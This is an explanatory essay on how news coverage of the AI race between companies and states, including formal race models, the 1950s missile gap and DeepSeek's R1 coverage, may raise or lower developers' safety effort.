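# News media and the AI race: how coverage helps or harms AI safety

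## How news reaches the people who decide how AI is built

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their leaders watch their competitors as they decide how long to test a model, how much to disclose about it and when to release it. News coverage affects those choices. Executives learn what rivals are doing, staff and customers learn what their employer or supplier has done, and officials learn what they might need to regulate. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, disagree about whether coverage makes development more or less careful.

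### The AI race

An AI race is a competition between developers or states that believe coming first will bring a large advantage, so each is tempted to trade caution for speed. The leading companies are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021; Google; and Elon Musk's xAI. Mint's *Cracks are appearing in OpenAI’s dominant façade* describes their rivalry as of November 2025 and traces it to a winner-takes-all mindset that goes back to Microsoft's Windows monopoly, Google's hold on search and Amazon's on online shopping.

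The US government also believes the country is competing with China. *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's programme, describes the United States as racing for "global dominance" in AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that the race narrative has taken hold in the United States, but that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) contains the stronger claim that the US-China race began as a fiction and that the race that exists is mostly between American companies.

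Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* that people who believe they might miss out in an AI race may feel obliged to cut corners on safety, whether or not that belief is true. Few of them can see inside a rival's laboratory, so much of that belief must come from what they read and hear.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three worked at OpenAI, gave an influential explanation of why a company whose leaders value safety would spend too little on it. Safety effort is the time, money and speed a developer gives up to make a system less likely to cause harm, and this sacrifice is greatest when being first is worth most. An early lead can bring patents or trade secrets, users who find it hard to switch, and first call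 on scarce chips, data and researchers. Suppose two developers would each like to spend three more months on testing. If only one of them does, it loses the lead. Neither can be sure what the other will do, so both cut testing short and release riskier products than either wanted. This is a collective action problem, because everyone would prefer the careful outcome but no developer can be careful alone without falling behind.

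The argument assumes that coming first brings an advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not, since latecomers can free-ride on the leader's research and enter a market they understand better. The argument also applies to a race with no finish line, because companies perpetually trying to stay ahead of each other feel the same pressure as long as the race is close.

Two episodes from 2026 fit the pattern. Murgia's Financial Times commentary *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* recounts how Anthropic opposed the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance, and how the Trump administration then publicly cut ties with it. Within hours OpenAI had signed its own deal with the Pentagon, claiming that it had negotiated safeguards independently. The same year, Anthropic pulled back on a pledge to halt or withhold models if it could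 not guarantee proper safety measures in advance, citing pressure from competitors as one reason. This is weaker evidence than the Pentagon case, where the rival's gain was public, because it relies on the company's own explanation of a decision that also suited it commercially.

Makers of ordinary products have some incentive to make them safe, because customers avoid manufacturers whose products hurt them. Askell and colleagues doubt that this works well for AI. Customers cannot inspect a complex model for safety any more than airline passengers can inspect flight software, and they will not pay more for a safe system if they cannot tell it from a risky one. Many of the people an accident would harm are also not customers, so they cannot respond by refusing to buy. Askell and colleagues give the example of a Volkswagen recall over brakes, where a failure would have endangered pedestrians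 as well as the people in the car. News can help inform customers, but it can protect bystanders only by reaching someone other than the customer.

### What counts as news

For AI developers, the news media that matter are newspapers, news agencies, broadcasters, trade and specialist outlets, newsletters, and prominent commentators, some of whom have never worked in a newsroom. Newsletters and commentators matter because few people decide how AI is built, and a publication with a few thousand readers may have a lot of influence if those readers are engineers, investors and legislative staff. Transformer, a weekly briefing on AI, is a typical example. In its 20 November 2026 issue, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) covered California's new safety proposals, a revised federal bill and Anthropic's stock-market listing, and argued against despair about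 AI policy.

Reporting, opinion and company publicity deserve different degrees of trust, and one week in September 2026 produced an example of each. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on his own website, calling on the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that safety work could catch up. The essay is company publicity, however sincere, because the head of a company with a stake in the issue chose what went into it. The next day, the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reported President Trump's answer when journalists asked him about slowing down ("whoever wins AI wins"), along with what other officials and politicians had said. Four days later, Tech Policy Press published an opinion piece, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), under the label "Perspective". Karpf agreed with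 Amodei that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, but observed that Anthropic was winning that race, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was perhaps not the right party to set the pace.

In practice, these categories overlap. The Associated Press got part of its story from an essay Amodei had published. The newsletter post *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relayed an Axios report about unease inside Anthropic and OpenAI and added the writer's own commentary, so subscribers read the reporting and the opinion together.

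### From a story to a decision

A news story changes what an AI developer does if it reaches someone who can withhold something the developer needs or impose something it would rather avoid.

Users can stop using a company's products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists reputation among the incentives for safe development, because companies seen as safer will probably attract customers and the best staff more easily. This is reasoning about incentives, without a measurement of how many customers left. News that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice gives its users a personal reason to switch. They have much less reason to switch over news that the company guards its unreleased models badly, because that danger falls on everybody.

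AI companies notice when employees and recruits withhold their labour, because skilled researchers are scarce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. He adds that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media. He is praising his own strategy, however, and gives no numbers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the mechanism exists but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite whatever practice the company is proud of, giving its rivals a false idea of what recruits care about.

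Staff are also the source of many stories. According to the Axios report that Parekh relays, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described employees at both companies who no longer believed their most capable models could be safely released. Employees who talk to a reporter can raise a concern with legislators, investors and their own senior managers at once, which is hard to do from inside the company.

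Investors can react to news by withholding capital or selling their shares. Mint reported that Microsoft's shares fell 3% after it announced an investment in Anthropic in November 2025, when OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of spending commitments had already made the market nervous. But investors were worried about money rather than safety. They may dislike a safety scandal because it could bring lawsuits or regulation, but they may also dislike a developer that delays a profitable product to test it. Anthropic's listing, at a valuation that Hashim and colleagues put at $1.3 trillion, lets public investors respond to its conduct daily, but it is unclear whether they will reward caution or punish it.

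Rival developers are the least predictable audience. They can copy a safety practice that wins a competitor good publicity, as Amodei hopes, or withhold cooperation from a developer they distrust. They can also shorten their own testing when they read that a competitor is about to release something better. Researchers use formal models of the race to try to work out which response is most likely, which depends on how close the race is and how much each side knows.

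Legislators and regulators can require changes that others can only request. The California proposals that Hashim and colleagues describe would provide for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. Government action is also best suited to harms that fall on people who never bought the product. Its weakness is that legislators also read about Chinese progress in AI, which may discourage them from regulating even as stories about dangerous models encourage them to. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that both American parties believe regulation must not hamper the country's ability to outcompete China, and cites a May 2025 Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of winning.

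### Three kinds of effect

Researchers who study the press have names for what coverage does along these routes.

News coverage influences which issues people and governments treat as important, an effect called agenda-setting. For example, weeks of stories about AI systems breaking into outside computers might lead a senator to hold a hearing on AI instead of one on farm prices, even if no journalist called for a hearing.

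Framing is when the way journalists or others describe an issue affects what people think about it. For example, readers are likely to judge the proposals in Amodei's September essay more favorably if journalists describe it as a safety warning than if they describe it as the market leader's attempt to write its own rules.

A reputational penalty is the loss of users, staff, investors or political goodwill that follows when people learn of bad conduct. A developer suffers one when a sought-after researcher reads that it skipped promised safety tests and takes a job elsewhere. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models this penalty as a substitute for formal regulation, but one that fails if the reporting is unreliable. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds that commentators' own reputations must depend on getting the facts right.

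### Two views of the press

Some people argue that journalism is a neglected way to steer AI. They have made the case on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where many people concerned with AI risk write. They reason that most plans for making AI safer depend on companies, governments or voters to act, and that these people act on what they know. Journalists can find loopholes in a draft law, uncover conduct a company would rather hide, and explain a technical risk to people who will never read a technical paper. Shakeel Hashim estimated, around the start of 2025, that some 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time. If the work matters and hardly anyone does it, one more competent reporter should make an unusually large difference.

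*Why Talk to Journalists*, a post by a journalist who covers AI, extends the argument from reporters to their sources. People inside AI companies and safety organisations can expose wrongdoing, point to early real-world examples of a risk, or explain why a piece of political news bears on safety. A single quotation may change what an article is about. In a CNN story about a suicide that involved ChatGPT, for example, an anonymous former OpenAI employee said that the top companies were "all rushing as fast as they can to get stuff out", which made the story partly about the AI race. The journalist tells sources who fear being misquoted that it happens less often than they think, and that an article with an error in it may still do more good than harm. When insiders refuse to talk, reporters are left with corporate press officers and people with fewer scruples.

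The opposing position is that the press, as it works now, mostly amplifies companies and fear. Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* presents several critics who hold some part of this view. Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute says journalists accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny and cast a new technology as utopian or dystopian, with more careful coverage arriving months later. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, says reporters announce a product and move on before anyone knows whether it worked. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic says reporters rush to cover whatever their social media feeds are discussing, and that prominent people in AI encouraged this by announcing that their products would put most people out of work, so the fear and the publicity came partly from the same source.

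The advocates could accept most of this. They complain about thin coverage themselves, and give it as a reason to train more reporters. They also acknowledge that sources have their own motives. *Why Talk to Journalists* lists gossip, status, slandering competitors and a sense of obligation among people's reasons for talking, though a commenter protested that this was far too cynical about human beings. The two camps disagree about whether better journalism would be common enough to outweigh the ordinary kind. Neither one excellent investigation nor a hundred credulous product announcements would settle that, since the investigation may have changed a company's conduct and the announcements may have changed nothing.

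Even when government responds quickly to a story, it can be hard to tell whether the coverage caused the response. A day after Amodei's essay appeared, reporters were asking the president about it, and Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said he expected officials to meet that week to discuss the next steps on AI. But officials might well have met without the coverage. The Associated Press also reported that some members of Congress had already been warning about AI, that voters were angry about data centres, and that the Chinese president was due in Washington later that month, with AI a likely subject. A story helps AI safety if it leads to more safety effort or oversight than there would have been had nobody published it, and does harm if it leads to less.

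## A model of the race, and what news about rivals does to it

A developer may cut its testing short if it reads that a rival has caught up, and take more care if it reads that the rival is far behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this with a small mathematical model, and much of the later theory of AI races builds on it. Its most surprising result is that teams can become more dangerous as they learn more about each other. If that is right, even accurate reporting about rivals can do harm.

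### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, set at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. A team with a capability of 0.9 and safety of 0.5 scores 0.4, so it loses to a team with a capability of 0.7 and safety of 0.2, which scores 0.5.

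In the model, only the winner's AI matters. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad the team thinks a rival's success would be. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care which team succeeds, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

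*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, points out that these payoffs assume a disaster hurts every competitor equally. That assumption fits a catastrophe better than a faulty product, which might ruin one company and help its competitors.

### How a lead becomes safety

Suppose two teams lead the field and each knows the other's capability. The gap between their capabilities is Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but if it is too careful, the runner-up can overtake it by being less careful.

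If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing safety below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of less than s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e, so losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

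The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. That level is the leader's lead divided by enmity (e), or 1 if the lead is larger than e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, leaving a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to the runner-up and losing only 0.25, so the runner-up would overtake the leader.

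If both teams read that the lead is only 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Doubling enmity to 1 while the lead stays at 0.2 has the same effect. In this model, a story that makes the rival look closer can do as much damage as one that makes the rival's victory look more frightening.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team's capability is public. They thought the first was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what money and staff they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

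The formulas for two teams give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows because a team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has less reason to take risks. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones cut corners on safety to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, strong teams also cut corners if a strong rival is close behind.

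The order of the last two columns reverses between the rows. If teams know only their own capability, a reckless team usually wins only when all the teams are weak, which is unlikely when capability varies widely. A close contest between two strong teams is more common. But when enmity is low and the range of capability is narrow, publishing everyone's capability can be less dangerous than leaving each team to guess about the others. The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* omits this exception, so it overstates the case against information.

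### What each kind of story changes

Most news about an AI race affects one of the quantities in the model:

| Story | What changes | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's new system almost matches the leader's | The believed lead shrinks | Falls |
| A rival's system disappoints or arrives late | The believed lead grows | Rises |
| A rival's victory would be intolerable | Enmity rises | Falls |
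| Rivals start a joint project or share discoveries | Enmity falls | Rises |
| A company got ahead by skipping tests | Capability seems to matter less than taking risks | Falls |
| A new competitor enters | Close contests become more likely | Usually falls |
| A leak reveals what a rival can do | Private information becomes public | Depends on enmity and how close the teams are |

Benchmark scores mostly affect the believed lead, while talk of a race with China mostly affects enmity. A single article can do both.

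It is hard for any developer to know how many competitors it has. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. They warn that racing promotes secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Secrecy also leaves reporters more dependent on what developers choose to announce.

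Stories about how terrible a disaster would be have no obvious place in the table, because the model fixes the value of a disaster at 0. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players who all share the catastrophe may race however large it is. Waiting is normally sensible when a mistake would do serious harm, but fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting.

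This approach assumes that developers gain speed by giving up safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts this but objects to treating a rival's behaviour as fixed, because when one side races, its opponents become more likely to race too. A report that a competitor is speeding up can therefore help to cause a race.

### When small leads decide less

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so a laboratory slightly behind may still make the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added this uncertainty to a model of a race between two states developing a dangerous military technology, which could be advanced AI.

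Their main addition is decisiveness, m, which measures how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the probability that state 1 beats state 2 is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718, not enmity. A lead of 0.2 in k wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader is certain to win and the equations become those of Armstrong and colleagues.

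In this model, publishing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety to win. When decisiveness is high, close contests do more damage, so public information is more dangerous than private. When decisiveness is low, cutting safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, so close rivals have less reason to be reckless and public information is safer. In the simulation that Emery-Xu and colleagues report, with enmity at 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous than private above a decisiveness of about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

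With this revision, whether accurate news about a rival is harmful depends on how much a small lead is worth, which nobody has measured for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this decisiveness. They expect it to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when developers are improving something that already exists. Their example is the atomic bomb. Around 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer what building a bomb would take. American spending grew enormously, and the project later went ahead with its first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

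News can also change people's beliefs about how decisive a race is. A story that the finish line is near makes each month of testing seem more damaging to a developer's chances of winning, even if the story contains no news about a particular rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can increase risk in this way. Their example was media excitement about language models, which they contrasted with a survey in which experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at every task by 2060. Their warning does not depend on this example, which has dated quickly.

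### When a distant rival permits caution

A leader that knows its rival is far behind can use more of its lead to work on safety. The rival may also decide that competing is pointless. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest this helps explain why countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which could build nuclear weapons, have not raced to do so. The gap between them and the nuclear powers is public knowledge, and they would risk retaliation for little gain. The researchers attribute North Korea's decision to go ahead to its greater enmity.

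Knowing about a large gap is less reassuring when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. It finds that a weaker state holds back until it catches up if it is not very capable or if enmity is only moderate. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise related work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap increases the danger when enmity is high, because a desperate laggard may prefer a reckless attempt to certain defeat.

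The loser can also cause harm if it tests or releases its own version. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the risk grows. Each side benefits less from its own caution, so it takes less care. AI companies are in roughly this position, since the second-place developer also trains and releases powerful models.

News that a rival is less of a threat may arrive too late to matter. Albert Einstein said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, and by then it had money, staff and momentum.

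### False news: the missile gap

These models assume that whatever competitors know about each other is true, but a false report can be worse than no report. For example, the leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 should choose safety of 0.4. If it wrongly believes it is 0.2 behind, it will use the formula for the trailing side and choose safety of only 0.2.

False reassurance can be dangerous too. If the leader believes its lead is 0.25 when it is really 0.2, it chooses safety of 0.5. A rival that knows the truth can then win with safety just under 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to slightly over 70%, from the 60% it would be if the leader knew its true lead.

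The United States made the first kind of mistake in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union announced in August 1957 that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a dangerous Soviet lead in these weapons.

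The press spread the idea. The National Security Agency's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a memoir by one of its analysts, describes numerous reports that the Soviets had hundreds of operational launchers while the United States had none. In *The Growing Missile Gap*, a typical warning published in The Reporter magazine, retired brigadier general Phillips (1959) asked whether the Soviet Union might soon be able to attack without fearing retaliation.

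According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the first Soviet ICBM went on combat duty in January 1960, and the Soviets had deployed only two by the end of that year. In late 1957 the CIA had expected them to have 100 by 1960, and Air Force intelligence had expected 500. The United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap.

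The press contributed to the overestimate of Soviet missiles but did not start it. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, blames Soviet secrecy and deception, poor intelligence, biased analysis, selective leaks, and exaggeration by the press and politicians. In one 1960 estimate, the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by the middle of 1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. A larger threat meant more money for the Air Force, and the Army and Navy competed with it for funds. Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in the book, writes that the leading Democratic critics had heard only the Air Force's figures. They were comparing missiles the Soviets might build with missiles the Americans planned to build.

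President Eisenhower publicly doubted the gap, but he could not publish his best evidence because it came from secret U-2 spy flights. The NSA analyst recalls that in April 1960 a study group from several intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviets had only one operational ICBM site. The public did not know about that conclusion either. The alarming estimates leaked to newspapers more easily than the evidence against them. *Ike May Hit Out Today at Rocket-Race 'Leaks'*, a newspaper report of the time, describes the president's anger about the leaks.

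John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that he received an intelligence briefing on it during the campaign. It is less clear whether he knew the gap was false. The NSA analyst thinks Kennedy was repeating the official estimates at the time, but according to research cited by the Arms Control Association, he chose the Air Force's numbers over what administration officials told him.

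In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that the Soviets probably had no more ICBMs than the United States. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* reports that headlines the next day announced that the missile gap no longer existed, and that an uproar followed in the White House. Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that Kennedy by then feared the Soviets and others might believe his own campaign claims of American weakness, so he had a senior defence official give a speech setting out the real strength of American forces. Preble finds in *Missile Gap* that public concern faded only after October 1961.

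The arms build-up continued after the correction. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the United States had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4 in 1961, and more than 1,000 in 1965. According to an AbeBooks listing for Preble's book, Kennedy raised the defence budget by more than 15% within months of his inauguration through two additional appropriations, and his administration used the myth to justify the build-up.

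The Air Force would have argued for more missiles even without news coverage. But Eisenhower, who had better information, resisted the pressure for years, while politicians who relied on leaks and public reports demanded faster production. This suggests that coverage added pressure, although it does not show how many extra missiles resulted. The episode is also better evidence about beliefs than about safety. It shows a country that was ahead behaving as if it were behind, but it does not show that the country tested each missile less carefully.

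Emery-Xu and colleagues think a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. That is plausible, since it would have revealed how few missiles the Soviets had, but Khrushchev wanted to hide that. Competitors often gain from looking stronger than they are, so they are least likely to volunteer the facts that would reassure their rivals.

Wohlstetter (1974), a nuclear strategist whose own warnings had added to the alarm of 1959, argued that the United States expected a missile gap for about three years, then underestimated Soviet deployments for much longer. He was answering people who had concluded from the missile gap that governments always exaggerate their rivals' strength. Reporters who discount every alarming claim can also misjudge the size of a lead.

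### A true figure with a misleading meaning: DeepSeek's R1

The coverage of DeepSeek in January 2025 was harder to classify as true or false. On 20 January, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1, a model that anyone could download and that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. Many reports said it had cost less than $6 million to build, a tiny fraction of what American developers were spending.

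The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the earlier model on which it built R1. It was the estimated cost of renting chips for V3's final training run. The report stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded the cost of buying the company's chips and paying its staff. Readers who compared it with an American company's total budget were comparing the cost of one training run with the cost of running a whole business.

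On 27 January, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train advanced AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips. Donald Trump called DeepSeek's progress a "wake-up call" for American industry. Opponents of American restrictions on chip exports to China took R1 as proof that the restrictions had failed, while Amodei argued that the model made them more important.

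Later evidence supported the narrow claim about cost. In a September 2025 paper in Nature, DeepSeek reported that the additional training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000. R1 was a capable model, so the news that a Chinese developer had come close to the American leaders was largely true. The broader conclusion that cheap training would destroy demand for chips was wrong, and Nvidia's shares had recovered their losses by the summer of 2025.

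In the model's terms, the coverage reduced the lead American developers believed they had, and the political reaction probably increased enmity. The clearest sign of a response came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who praised R1 and said his company would bring forward some releases. He did not say whether any of them would get less testing as a result.

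## Calling AI development a race

The race frame presents AI development as a contest with a finish line, a winner and losers. A journalist who reports that DeepSeek's R1 nearly matches an American model is describing competition, but would be using the race frame if they added that China may soon win. Critics fear that the frame could bring about the race it describes. Its defenders answer that a race is already under way and that the public ought to know.

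### Competition without a finish line

A race needs a prize that whoever finishes first can keep from everyone else. Carmakers, by contrast, have competed for more than a century, and none of them expects to win permanently. In the strongest version of the AI race story, the prize is AGI or superintelligence, which would give the first country to build it lasting military and economic dominance. A race also needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, as the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh points out in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes.

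In slides for a talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished a race to AGI from many separate AI competitions whose leaders keep changing. He noted that "Beliefs matter" and that a race might emerge later, once AGI seemed imminent and people thought the leader could become unassailable.

People who agree that there is a race often disagree about how to win it. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates military victory, which resembles building nuclear weapons first, from economic victory, which resembles securing oil. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, took the economic view, saying that winning means the world runs on American technology rather than China's. A country that comes second in an economic race still has products to sell, so it has less reason to gamble on an untested system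 than a country that expects to lose everything.

A reporter can describe rivalry without assuming any of this, for example by citing Brookings' finding that China's best models trail American ones by several months or more. That finding compares products without implying that either country is heading for a particular goal or that a lead of several months would decide anything.

### How the story could make itself true

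*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) is the classic warning about race talk. It treats the race narrative and an actual race as separate dangers, either of which could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. It also considers other ways to describe the development of powerful AI that might encourage collaboration. Ó hÉigeartaigh later called the story of a US-China race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", arguing that it misrepresents China and could become self-fulfilling.

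The prophecy has four steps:

1. News coverage describes AI development as a race.
2. Decision-makers believe it.
3. Because they believe it, they spend less on safety and refuse to cooperate with the other side.
4. The other side sees this and does the same, so there is now a real race.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues that a race, whether "a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely. Chatham House (2023) warns that a state may sidestep ethical rules if it thinks gaining an advantage is urgent enough, or come to value those rules only as a way to get ahead.

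Coverage can create a race only if all four steps hold. For instance, if officials believed there was a race before they read about it, a reporter who avoided the word "race" would change little.

### How often the news uses the frame

Race language is common in American news about AI. For *Contending Frames*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. The paper compares four ways of writing about AI: as a competition, as killer robots, as an economic gold rush and as the end of work. Competition was the most common.

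That result doesn't show that competition is the main theme of AI news, because CSET counted only the four frames it had chosen. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a smaller study of 399 articles in three leading American newspapers. Most AI stories in that sample ran in the business and technology pages and were chiefly about productivity and profit.

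Counts of competition language also include articles that mention rivalry without presenting AI development as a race. *RheFrameDetect* (2021), which presents software for finding such language in news articles, gives as one example a sentence about the Chinese company iFlyTek often beating Facebook, DeepMind and IBM's Watson in speech-processing competitions. A reporter could mention those results without believing that anyone will win AI as a whole. Articles with competition language therefore probably outnumber those that use the race frame.

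Chinese outlets cover AI differently. *A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) compared the Washington Post with the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. The Washington Post was more critical of AI, while the South China Morning Post presented it as a source of economic growth and global influence. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* summarises a 2024 study which found that writers in Chinese state-aligned media emphasised national pride and optimism and almost never framed AI as a risk. This supports the claim that the race story is stronger in the West. But talk of global influence also implies competition, and readers who hear about national success and hardly anything about danger may not be cautious either.

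### Who promotes the China race story

Much of the race language comes from the people journalists quote. CSET's *Mainframes* found that, in the United States, people who used the competition frame to urge action came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Such appeals were more common in Defense One, which mixes news with opinion, than in the news agency Reuters.

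Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used the China argument for years. In 2017, a defence contractor and a think tank sponsored an article in The Atlantic that compared the contest with the space race. The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2019, The Intercept reported similar warnings from Silicon Valley, including a call by Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, for an American AI programme modelled on the nuclear arms race.

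Three later examples show what companies wanted in return for winning. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post to tell the president that America "Must Win the AI War". A code on the page linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Scale AI sold services to the Pentagon and had won a $249 million defence deal in 2022.

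The second was a campaign against regulation. California's SB 1047 was the first American proposal to require safety testing of powerful models before release. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI".

OpenAI used the argument most broadly, in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan. The company mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. The argument is weakest for the copyright proposal, because copyright disputes have little to do with national survival.

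The AI Now Institute calls the arms race story "a critical asset" for American AI companies because it helps them win patronage from their own government and perhaps from others. That motive doesn't make the companies wrong. People who worry about AI safety have also promoted the story. Dario Amodei has argued for tighter controls on chip exports so that China does not build powerful AI first, while Nvidia wants looser ones. The race story can therefore be used to support opposing policies, and companies with opposing interests use it against each other.

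Transformer isn't neutral either. The article's writer co-wrote a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor. The article discloses that the newsletter's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's chip policy.

### Whether people believe it

American officials talk as if they believe AI development is a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every private conversation they had with senior Biden officials came back to the subject of China.

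It is less clear that news coverage persuaded officials. Transformer traces the Biden administration's thinking to a 2021 government commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and to think tanks whose staff moved into the White House. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner said the survival of the free world was at stake, has also reportedly been influential in Washington, according to *Against racing to AGI*. Officials who hear from advisers that AI development is a race would probably believe it even if newspapers stopped using the word.

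US officials don't always act as if they are racing China to AGI. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has dismissed the idea that AGI is imminent.

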